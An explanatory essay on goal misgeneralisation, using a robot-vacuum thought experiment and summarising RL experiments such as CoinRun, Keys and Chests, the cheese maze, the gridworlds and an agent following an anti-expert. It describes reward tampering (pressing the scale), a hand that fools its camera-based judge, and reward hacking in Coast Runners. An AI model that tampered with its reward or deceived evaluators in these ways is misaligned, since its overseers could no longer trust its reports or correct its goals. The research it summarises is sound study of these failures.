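A robot whose objective is to put dust in its bag would have no reason to press the scale, since pressing adds no dust. In a training home without plants, it behaves the same as a robot whose objective is a high scale reading, as long as neither has discovered that the scale can be pressed. To tell them apart, the designers could put a robot that knows it can vacuum up soil or press the scale in a room with a pot of soil and an exposed scale. The bag-filler would go to the pot, while the other robot would press the scale if that raised the reading faster.

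Tampering also differs from fooling a sensor that works properly. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera. The camera worked as designed, but its picture made the person judging the hand think it had succeeded.

### The three objectives

Shah and colleagues sort these failures using three objectives, which they take from a 2018 post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team:

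- the ideal objective, or "wishes", is the hypothetical objective that describes the good behaviour the designers have in mind;
- the design objective, or "blueprint", is the one they actually use to build the system;
- the revealed objective, or "behaviour", is the one that best describes what happens.

Reward misspecification is a gap between what the designers want and what they reward, while goal misgeneralisation is a gap between what they reward and what the robot does. In the standard example, the designers want less dust on the floor and reward the robot for that, but in a home with a plant it fills its bag instead. If they had rewarded it for the weight of the bag, the fault would be reward misspecification, because the reward itself would differ from what they want.

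The scheme works less well for a perception error. A robot that mistakes soil for floor dust and one whose goal is to fill its bag can behave identically around a flowerpot, so their behaviour there would reveal the same objective. Shah and colleagues also say that a system has no unique revealed objective, because its goals, as they define them, depend on the environment.

### Is it only a capability failure?

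One might object that the robot handled the flowerpot badly because it lacked ability. It had never seen a plant, and a cleverer robot would have done better. On this view, we don't need a wrong goal to explain the failure.

Shah and colleagues guard against this by also requiring that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, even though it does something else. They call a system capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning, such as brief further training, to do the task well, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch. The definition is provisional, and they don't say how little tuning is enough.

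A simpler check for the vacuum cleaner is to take the plant pot out of the room and run the robot again. If it now removes 50 g of dust in 25 minutes, it could have cleaned that floor all along. If it gets stuck under the sofa with or without the pot, the objection is correct and the robot has a capability failure.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows the same contrast in a trained agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and had learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It didn't change course, even though it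 could observe the penalties.

Following the wrong bot also did more damage than incompetence would have. It led to a heavily negative total, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The vacuum cleaner's scores don't show this difference. With a 25-minute battery, the bag-filler and a robot that immediately gets stuck both score 0, but only the bag-filler destroys the plant. Better driving and digging would help it empty the pot sooner.

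The extra condition changes how some cases are classified. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and fail to earn a high reward. In a home where the carpet is too thick for the robot's brush to lift any dust, the bag-filler would still empty the pots. Under this definition that is goal misgeneralisation, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, since no robot with that brush could have cleaned the floor.

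The objection is strongest for perception errors. Shah and colleagues illustrate the limits of a capability with an assistant that books flights by weighing price, number of stops and night travel. Changing the three weights can make it choose the most expensive flight, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no such feature to weigh. Similarly, a robot whose sensors can't distinguish soil from floor dust lacks the ability to treat the plant correctly. But if a few labelled pictures would teach it the difference, it counts as capable, and taking the soil may count as goal misgeneralisation on Shah and colleagues' definition.

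### Can a reward be correct in homes that training never reached?

The standard example assumes that the reward was correct. This assumption is easy to check in the training homes but harder to make sense of elsewhere.

Suppose two companies train robots from the same starting weights, with the same random choices, in the same homes without plants. Company A bases the reward on the dust left on the floor, and Company B bases it on the weight of the bag. All the dust that leaves the floor goes straight into the bag, so both companies record the same reward at every step. The trained robots are therefore identical, and in a home with a plant, both empty the soil from the pot.

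Under the three-objectives scheme, Company A's case is goal misgeneralisation, because its formula gives nothing for soil, while Company B's is a misspecified reward, because its formula would give 500 for the pot. But neither company ever used its formula to score a pot, so the difference between the formulas had no effect on the robot.

Hubinger's post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, would be trying to do what people want. According to a footnote, such a model does as well as possible on every input it ever encounters, which would include homes with plants. In those homes, a perfect robot on Company B's formula would empty the pot, so the formula fails the test. Company A's formula passes if the goal is only a less dusty floor.

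The reward for a new case is clear enough when it comes from a formula, because anyone can compute it. It is less clear when the reward comes from people. A judge who sees only the full bag might approve, but might not after also seeing the plant, so the reward depends on what we assume the judge sees. Shah and colleagues had this problem with the language model InstructGPT. They couldn't tell how the human raters would have scored a refusal to answer a harmful question.

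The post *Outer vs inner misalignment* avoids the question by classifying failures by their cause. No training takes place in the new home, so the reward there can't have caused the failure. The possible causes are the rewards the robot received in training and the way it generalised from them. Every reward the companies gave was right, so on this account both have the same problem, an inner alignment failure.

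But a failure can have more than one cause. If one of Company B's 200 training homes had contained a plant, the scale would have rewarded the robot for taking its soil. That reward would have been wrong, but the robot might have learned to fill its bag even without that reward. The post describes failures caused "primarily" by one factor or the other, and it isn't obvious how to measure how much each contributed.

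The labels also depend on whose job it was to account for plants. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. In that sense, leaving plants out of the training homes was a specification error, even at Company A. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends settling this by deciding which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. This is sensible advice for a company planning a product, but it makes the boundary between the labels partly a matter of choice.

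The same robot needs a different repair at each company because more training, in homes with plants and with a 25-minute battery, would affect it differently. Company A's formula gives the bag-filler 0 and a floor-cleaner 50, so training would put pressure on the robot to change. Company B's formula gives the bag-filler 500 and the floor-cleaner 50, so training would strengthen the fault.

### Turner's criticism of the division

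In the essay that CHAI summarised, Alex Turner goes beyond the difficulty of sorting cases and argues that a reward need not describe the intended goal at all. He compares the loss function to a chisel, which shapes the statue but doesn't have to look like it. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake, but the treats move the dog towards standing.

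Turner also argues that perfect inner alignment could be harmful. An agent that cares only about the output of a grading procedure will look for ways to get high grades, including by exploiting errors in the procedure. A robot vacuum that cared only about the output of its reward formula would have good reason to press on the scale. Turner would prefer an agent that cares about the thing itself, in this case the floor.

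Turner's main evidence comes from humans. People have reward circuitry in their brains, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not trying to activate that circuitry. Turner concludes that human values arose through what are, in the standard terms, inner alignment failures, and that a plan to eliminate all such failures rules out the only process known to have produced those values. The human case shows that good values need not copy a reward signal, but not how to produce them in a machine, whose training differs from a human upbringing in many ways.

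Krakovna and colleagues warn that rewards meant only to shape behaviour during training can change which behaviour scores best, unless they have a special mathematical form. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers rewarded an agent for hitting green blocks along the track to encourage it to finish the race. The agent went round in circles hitting the same blocks. Treats work for the dog partly because the trainer can stop rewarding lifted paws once the dog has learned to do more.

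Turner mainly criticises the three-step strategy described earlier, and says he objects to some uses of the inner/outer distinction more than others. He quotes another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, who doubts that one can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. Christiano mostly uses the terms to describe a similar two-step plan.

On Turner's view, Company B's scale is not a bad training tool merely because it would reward soil too highly. In homes without plants, it trains the robot in exactly the same way as Company A's floor measurements. If that training had produced a robot whose goal was a clean floor, Company B would have had a good cleaner despite its faulty reward formula.

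## Experiments in which trained agents pursued a proxy

Researchers have trained agents that go wrong in much the same way as the bag-filling robot. Most of these agents play simple video games, where researchers can easily build a new situation and watch what happens. The first demonstrations date from 2021 and 2022, and later studies have repeated some of them with more agents or closer measurement.

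Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiments in Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It normally trained on 100,000 levels. The researchers then changed one feature of the levels and let it play without further training. They repeated the training with several random seeds, which fix chance elements such as the starting weights, and saw the same behaviour each time.

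### Keys and Chests

The agent most like the bag-filling robot is one that hoards keys. Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019, and Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues built it by adapting a Procgen game called Heist. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. It picks up each key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys.

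The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Because keys were scarce, an agent could score well by concentrating on collecting them and opening chests along the way. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. It navigated new mazes easily, but earned much less reward than in training.

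The lower reward alone does not prove hoarding, since a level with fewer chests may offer less reward. A later version of the game by Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoids this problem. Their ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, and their test levels have ten keys and three chests, so an agent can open at most three chests in either kind. Agents trained almost entirely on ordinary levels did well on them. On the test levels, they did well at collecting keys but opened few chests.

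Keys in this game correspond to the dust in the vacuum's bag. In training, the agent could collect only a limited number of keys, and collecting them correlated with earning reward. The test levels, like the home with a potted plant, contained far more than the task required, and the agent spent its time collecting the extra keys.

The proxy relates to the intended goal differently in the two cases, however. Collecting keys is a means to what the designers wanted, because keys open the chests that give the reward. The vacuum cleans as a means to filling its bag, and a full bag does nothing for the floor.

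Hoarding keys only delays the agent, at least at first. Training discounted rewards by 0.1% a step, so a chest opened 50 steps late is worth about 5% less. This resembles the home with the 60-minute battery, where the bag-filler empties the pot and still has time for the floor. But the agent did not always get back to the chests. The game displays the inventory in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown there, which it already had.

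### CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right in training, next to a wall, and then moved it to random places within the agent's reach. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies. The researchers describe its goal as "move right" and checked this description using a wall that the agent could pass through.

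This is the simplest version of the vacuum example. In the training levels, running right takes the agent to both the coin and the end of the level, just as vacuuming in a home without plants both cleans the floor and fills the bag.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the researchers measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. They separately counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck, which they classed as capability failures. The agent trained on the standard levels missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so the coin seems to have had some influence on it.

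Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. They averaged their results over ten seeds and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. The agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin, which suggests they collected coins only by accident.

When Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Randomising 2% of levels had this effect even though an agent that always ran to the end of the level would have lost at most 2% of the available reward in training, or 0.2 points a level on average.

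Shah and colleagues varied how far they moved the coin instead of how often. They trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and these agents then found coins throughout the level. For the vacuum cleaner, moving the coin more often would be like putting a plant in one training home in 50. Moving it farther has no obvious counterpart, because it makes the proxy slightly unreliable in many levels rather than badly unreliable in a few.

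### The maze with cheese in one corner

The maze experiment follows a suggestion by Evan Hubinger. The agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. Procgen's ordinary maze game puts the cheese in a random place, but Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues always put it in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese at test time, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

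The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese at a random point in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since going to the exact corner no longer guaranteed the cheese.

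In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner split. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In many of the others it went to the corner, and in some it reached neither.

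Mini and colleagues predicted the agent's choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps along the path from the fork to the cheese. Their statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork still mattered after they allowed for the length of the path, so the agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even if the path there was long.

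In training, the cheese was always near the corner. An agent that headed for the corner and turned aside for any cheese it saw nearby would have scored well, even with a slightly larger region. This would explain the slow improvement as the region grew, although Mini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their result also suggests that a robot can pursue the right goal in some situations and the wrong one in others. A vacuum cleaner could empty a pot that stands near its charging dock but clean the floor properly when the pot is at the other end of the flat. A few test runs in a single home would then mislead the designers, whether the robot behaved well or badly.

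### How many revealing levels are enough?

If the 2% result in CoinRun holds more generally, training the vacuum cleaner in a few homes with plants might be enough to fix its behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this idea more thoroughly in their three maze games. Two are their own versions of Keys and Chests and of the cheese in the corner. In the third, the cheese lies on a dish in ordinary levels and away from it in the revealing ones. They varied the share of revealing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and scored each agent on 256 levels where the goal and the proxy differ.

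| Game | Proxy | Share of revealing levels at which standard training worked |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues) | Right-hand end of the level | 2%, the smallest share they tried above zero |
| Cheese on a dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | The dish | About 1% |
| Cheese in the corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | The corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Collecting keys | About 10% |

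Below these shares, the agents in the three maze games scored well on the proxy in the revealing levels. They had learned to navigate the mazes but used that skill to pursue the proxy. Theorem 1 had shown only that this could happen. Training the agents in the dish game for much longer made them slightly more robust.

The three games are similar and the same team trained agents on them in the same way, yet the share needed differed by a factor of about ten. So 2% is not a safe general rule, and a vacuum cleaner company can't use these figures to work out whether it needs a plant in one training home in 100 or in one in ten.

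### Monster Gridworld

In the experiments described so far, the researchers created the new situation by rearranging the level, but Shah and colleagues built a game in which the agent itself creates a new situation by playing well.

Monster Gridworld is a board of 14 × 14 squares that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points and the collision destroys the monster and the shield. The monsters chase the agent, and each has a 20% chance of moving twice in any turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them. The best strategy is to look for shields while there are monsters on the board and for apples once the monsters are gone.

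The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length. They discarded the best and worst runs for each length and tested the rest on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

The board almost always has monsters on it during the first 25 steps. In an episode of that length, an agent would do well whether it always preferred shields to apples or did so only when monsters were present. After 25 steps, the agents had often destroyed every monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields they no longer needed, so they ate fewer apples.

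The agents from the 100-step training had seen boards without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those from the 200-step training. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

The 25-step agents did not follow the proxy completely. They took fewer shields and more apples than an agent with a fixed preference for shields would have, but they adjusted less than the 200-step agents. Their training had contained the information they needed, because apples earned points and shields never did. As in the example of the lamp and the button, though, that information had little effect while both goals led to good scores.

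The vacuum cleaner would face a similar change if its designers trained it only with the 25-minute battery. It would leave 10 g of dust on the floor at the end of every run, so it would never encounter a clean floor in training. With a 60-minute battery in a home without plants, it would finish cleaning the floor after half an hour. A robot whose goal was to reduce the dust on the floor would then have nothing left to do, while one whose goal was to fill its bag would look for something else to vacuum, such as the ashes in the fireplace. Their behaviour would differ even if nobody brought a new object into the home.

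### Tree Gridworld

Tree Gridworld goes further, because the agent never stops learning and the game never starts afresh. The board has 10 × 10 squares and begins with ten trees. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. New trees grow at random, and they grow faster when more trees are standing. With n trees on the board, the chance of a new one at each step is

$$r=\max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right)$$

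Shah and colleagues set the lower limit r_min to one in a million, r_max to 0.3 and the maximum number of trees, n_max, to 10. With nine trees standing, the probability that a new one appears at each step is about 0.29. With one tree standing, it is about 0.09, and with none, it is one in a million. An agent that keeps the forest nearly full can therefore harvest an average of up to 29 trees in 100 steps, while one that cuts down the last tree waits an average of a million steps for the next.

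At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the board stayed full. Whenever it got better at chopping, it earned more reward. Up to this point, its experience fitted both "chop trees sustainably" and "chop trees as fast as possible". Its reward rose to a peak, but then it stripped the trees from most of the 256 copies of the board and earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when six or fewer remained, and the boards then usually had between six and nine.

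These figures come from one randomly chosen training run, but the researchers saw the same pattern with other seeds. When they set the lower limit to zero, so that trees could not grow back on an empty board, the agent cut down every tree and never recovered.

This resembles the bag-filling vacuum before it has learned to get at the soil. While it is clumsy, it behaves well and its scores improve with practice. The harm begins when it becomes skilful enough to empty the pot. In Tree Gridworld, the correction came after the harm, and with the lower limit at zero it came too late to help. Similarly, a plant that has lost its soil may die before the next round of training.

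It is less certain that this meets the researchers' own definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires that a little tuning be enough to make the agent do the intended task well. This agent took a long time to learn sustainable chopping, and the run does not show whether that was because it lacked the ability or because a bare board offers almost no reward to learn from.

### The agent that followed the anti-expert

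The agent discussed earlier that followed a bot through coloured spheres in the wrong order differs from the others in how its failure was discovered. DeepMind researchers had trained it for a project on cultural transmission, in which an agent learns by watching others. Shah and colleagues say they did not design the failure.

The game chose a random order for the spheres in each episode. In some episodes, the agent could learn the order by watching the expert bot instead of by trial and error. The expert could disappear partway through, so the agent also learned to remember the route. The agent was rewarded only for its own visits to the spheres, not for staying close to the bot.

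The researchers tested the agent in worlds of 32 × 32 metres with obstacles and five spheres, and the bot stayed for the whole episode. They ran 100 episodes with each of three bots: an expert, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always headed for a wrong sphere. The heavy penalties described earlier occurred in the episodes with the anti-expert.

Following the bot corresponds to filling the bag. In training it always led to the right spheres, because the only bot the agent met was an expert. The agent could observe its penalties, so a comparable robot would have a readout of the dust left on the floor, and would keep emptying the flowerpot while the readout stayed at 60 g. Following a bot had never led to a penalty in training, so the agent had never needed to learn when to stop.

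This case is better evidence than the gridworlds that the failure can arise in ordinary work, because the agent's training was not set up to produce it. The test was severe, however, because the bot went the wrong way at every turn. The training also included a side task in which the agent predicted the bot's position relative to its own. This task did not reward following, but it may have made the agent attend to the bot more than the game alone would have.

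### How often does this happen?

The experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. In most of them, researchers looked for a proxy that would match the goal in training, then built a test in which the two would differ. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, and that these examples therefore reveal little about how likely it is. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to count the agents that learned the intended goal under similar conditions.

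Image classifiers have also learned proxies without anyone planning it. Shah and colleagues point to one for judging skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Another, for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to report it in images from hospitals with sicker patients. A classifier only labels pictures, so saying it has a "goal" of finding rulers stretches the word. Still, these cases show that training data collected for real use can contain proxies as misleading as those in the games.

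The larger studies since 2022 have measured goal misgeneralisation more systematically, but they don't provide a failure rate either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found that changing only the random seed could change which of two objects an agent went for. Testing one robot vacuum would therefore not settle what a second one would do, even if the company trained it in the same homes.

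Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then on a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included some colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

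They wanted to know whether an agent's choices in these unfamiliar mazes would be consistent or erratic. To find out, they gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young worked out the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Their predictions identified the more popular object in 89.73% of cases, compared with about half for guessing.

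This matters because goal misgeneralisation requires coherent behaviour in new situations, and the agents' training hadn't required their choices between unfamiliar objects to be coherent. The agents trained in two stages also kept some attraction to features of their first goal, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. If a company retrains a vacuum that learned to fill its bag, it can't assume that the old objective has gone.

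The study does not measure how often agents chose wrongly. For an agent trained to reach a red cross, only 23 of the 276 pairs include one, and in the others its training did not determine which object was right. The researchers also used a single network design and learning algorithm, and one random seed for each agent.

Shah and colleagues suggest a more direct way to estimate how common the failure is. Researchers would list features that stayed the same throughout training, vary each one at test time, and calculate what fraction of the changes led to goal misgeneralisation. For the vacuum cleaner, the list might include the absence of plants and pets, the size of the battery and the position of the charging dock. The existing experiments give the vacuum's designers good reason to run such tests, but don't allow them to predict how many of the changes would reveal a fault.

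## What it means to say the robot has the goal of filling its bag

In the thought experiment, we assume the robot has the goal of filling its bag. Researchers studying a trained system must instead decide whether "it is trying to fill its bag" is a fair description, based on the network's millions of numbers and a record of what it did. The main papers on goal misgeneralisation use different tests for this, which can give different results for the same robot.

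### A goal inside the robot

Hubinger and colleagues set the strictest test, which concerns the robot's internals. Under this test, the robot has an objective of its own only if it is a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it searches for actions that score well on an objective represented inside it. The route planner described earlier does this.

A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but fails this test. Its designer did the searching, and the cap runs no search itself, so it isn't optimising for that outcome.

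The same paper also defines a looser notion, the behavioural objective, which is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Arguably everything has one, even a bottle cap. The cap's objective might be "1 for doing what the bottle cap in fact does, and 0 for anything else". The cap always scores 1, but this objective is useless for prediction, because we would have to know what the cap will do to work out which behaviour scores 1.

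An internal objective would explain why a robot heads for the pot in a home it has never seen. A planner would use that objective to work out a new way of filling the bag in each new home. But nobody can confirm that the robot has a planner just by watching it. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

### An objective that explains the behaviour better than a routine

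Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues look only at behaviour and compare two explanations of it. Their method comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett pointed out that we can predict a thing's behaviour from its mechanism, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

Whether a goal or a mechanism better describes a thing depends on the thing. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while Newtonian physics predicts the path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can play well without searching through future moves. Its mechanism is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights,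 so "it wants to win at Go" is a shorter description. By this standard, a robot made of reflexes can have a goal if the goal describes its behaviour better than a list of its reflexes does.

The method turns the comparison into a calculation. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning a record of the situations a system met and what it did in them:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\;p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$$

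$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d\in\Pi}\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\;p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)$$

The upper line treats the system as an agent, something that pursues an objective. R is one possible objective, such as dust in the bag, and 𝓡 is the set of objectives under consideration. The prior η_agt(R) is the weight the observer gives R before seeing any behaviour, and these weights add up to 1. p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. The sum, called the agent mixture, is therefore the probability of the trajectory if the system is an agent whose objective we don't know.

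The lower line gives the device mixture, which treats the system as a device, something that follows a fixed rule for reacting to its inputs. Here d is one such rule, such as "drive forward and turn right at a wall", Π is the set of rules, and η_dev(d) is the prior weight of each. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

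Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, it earns a low reward and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its trajectories.

In a small invented example of this, the robot vacuum makes ten moves, each in one of four directions. The observer considers two objectives, a clean floor and a full bag, and gives each a weight of one half. An agent takes the best direction for its objective with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with probability 1/30. The observer also considers two devices, each with a weight of one half. One follows the wall, with the same error rate, and the other moves at random.

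Suppose the pot is in the middle of the room, the floor dust is in the opposite direction, and all ten moves lead straight to the pot. This trajectory has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, under the full-bag objective, so its probability under the agent mixture is about 0.17. Its probability under the random device is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, and the other terms are far smaller. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 0.999997.

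Suppose the pot stands at the end of a wall, and a robot that simply followed the wall would reach it by the same ten moves. The wall-following device then explains the trajectory as well as the full-bag objective does, and the probability that the robot has that objective falls to one half. The designers could find out which explanation is right by moving the pot and seeing whether the robot still goes to it.

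### The gridworld figures

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation on a 20 × 20 board. Each possible objective was to reach a particular accessible square. The devices could react only to the kind of square directly ahead and to their own last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of each mixture, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
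|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralisation) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralising policy, the two logarithms differ by 15.9. If they are natural logarithms, the agent mixture makes the policy's path e^15.9, or about eight million, times as probable as the device mixture does. For the capability failure, the device mixture gives the path the higher probability. (The rounded figures of 72 and 69 would give about 0.047 instead of 0.0674, but rounding could explain the difference.) The misgeneralising policy and the fully successful one get the same probability because the calculation shows only that a policy is pursuing some goal.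 The evidence that the misgeneralising policy is pursuing the wrong goal is its low reward.

This is a modest test, because the researchers scripted the trajectories rather than taking them from a trained network. In the misgeneralisation case, the agent took the shortest path to the goal's old square. In the capability failure case, it moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the route it had supposedly memorised, which it then followed to the goal. The result shows that the formula can separate clear cases. The researchers acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments.

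The answer also depends on which explanations the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues recorded a system that turned whenever it met a wall, and their calculation classed it as a device. The four goals they considered were each to reach a particular balloon, and did not include avoiding walls. In another trajectory, a system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The calculation favoured the device explanation when agents had to keep a single goal, but strongly favoured the agent explanation when they could occasionally switch. A vacuum cleaner that set off for the pot and then went back to the floor could be classed either way for the same reason.

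### Behaviour that solves a task

Shah and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a system's behaviour is "consistent with a goal" in a given setting if we can view it as solving a task there, meaning that the system does the task well without further tuning. They explicitly don't require the system to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. For their own examples, they also looked for a nontrivial task on which the system scored close to the best possible.

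Several goals can fit the same behaviour. In a home without plants, the bag-filler's behaviour fits both the goal of cleaning the floor and the goal of filling the bag. In a home with a plant, if the robot's battery lasts 25 minutes, its behaviour fits only the goal of filling the bag. If the battery lasts 60 minutes, the behaviour fits both goals again, because the robot empties the pot and still finishes the floor.

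The next table applies the three tests to four robots in a home with a pot.

| Robot | Internal objective used in search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Better explained by an objective than by a routine (Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues) | Fills the bag well in this home (Shah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans routes that fill the bag | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moves skilfully from pot to pot by reflex | No | Probably, if a simple routine can't match its path | Yes |
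| Follows the wall, which happens to lead to the pot | No | No, once someone moves the pot | Yes, until someone moves the pot |
| Plans routes that fill the bag, but gets wedged under the sofa | Yes | No | No |

The bottom row shows that a robot can have an internal objective and still not behave competently. For a company deciding whether to sell a robot, what it does in customers' homes matters most, so the behavioural tests are more useful. These tests are less helpful for predicting what the robot will do in a home unlike any the designers have tried.

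### Three goals that fit the same record

Even if everyone agrees that the robot has a goal, its past behaviour may not show which one. Suppose it vacuums the floor in homes without plants, but vacuums the soil out of the pot in a home with a potted plant. This behaviour fits the goal "fill the bag", but it also fits "seek loose particles", since soil has many of them in one place. It fits "keep the motor loaded" too, if the brush motor works harder in soil than on a bare floor.

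The designers could use two tests to tell these possibilities apart. They could connect the hose to a bin outside the robot, so that vacuuming no longer fills the bag. They could also lay out a thick, clean rug that drags on the brush more than soil does.

| Goal | Hose leads to an outside bin | Clean rug next to the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the bag | Stops vacuuming | Goes to the pot |
| Seek loose particles | Carries on vacuuming | Goes to the pot |
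| Keep the motor loaded | Carries on vacuuming | Goes to the rug |

These predictions assume that the robot notices what has changed. The tests also distinguish only between goals that somebody has thought of. For example, a robot that sought brown surfaces would carry on with the hose disconnected and go to the pot, just like the particle-seeker. Offering clean brown cardboard would tell the two apart.

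Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues had the same problem in CoinRun, where the agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Both "move right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" fitted this behaviour. They tested the two descriptions by letting the agent pass through the wall. An agent with the goal of being at the wall should have stayed there, or gone back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right each time.

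### A network with two answers

The network that played CoinRun had a policy, or "actor", and a second output called a "critic", which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used this estimate to improve the policy, as many reinforcement learning methods do. In these agents, the actor and critic shared most of their layers.

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In runs with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training, but the policy ran straight past that point.

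The network's critic output appeared to favour the wall and its policy output appeared to favour moving right, but neither favoured the coin that the designers had rewarded. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected it to stop at the wall. Similarly, a robot vacuum's critic might give its highest estimate when the bag is full, while its policy steers the robot towards anything brown.

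However, the critic's estimate may not count as a second goal. The critic predicts reward and does not choose actions after training. It was never trained on the space beyond the end wall, so its lower estimate there may just be inaccurate. The result still shows that even a part of the network that estimates value can be a bad guide to what the agent will do.

### Inside a maze-solving network

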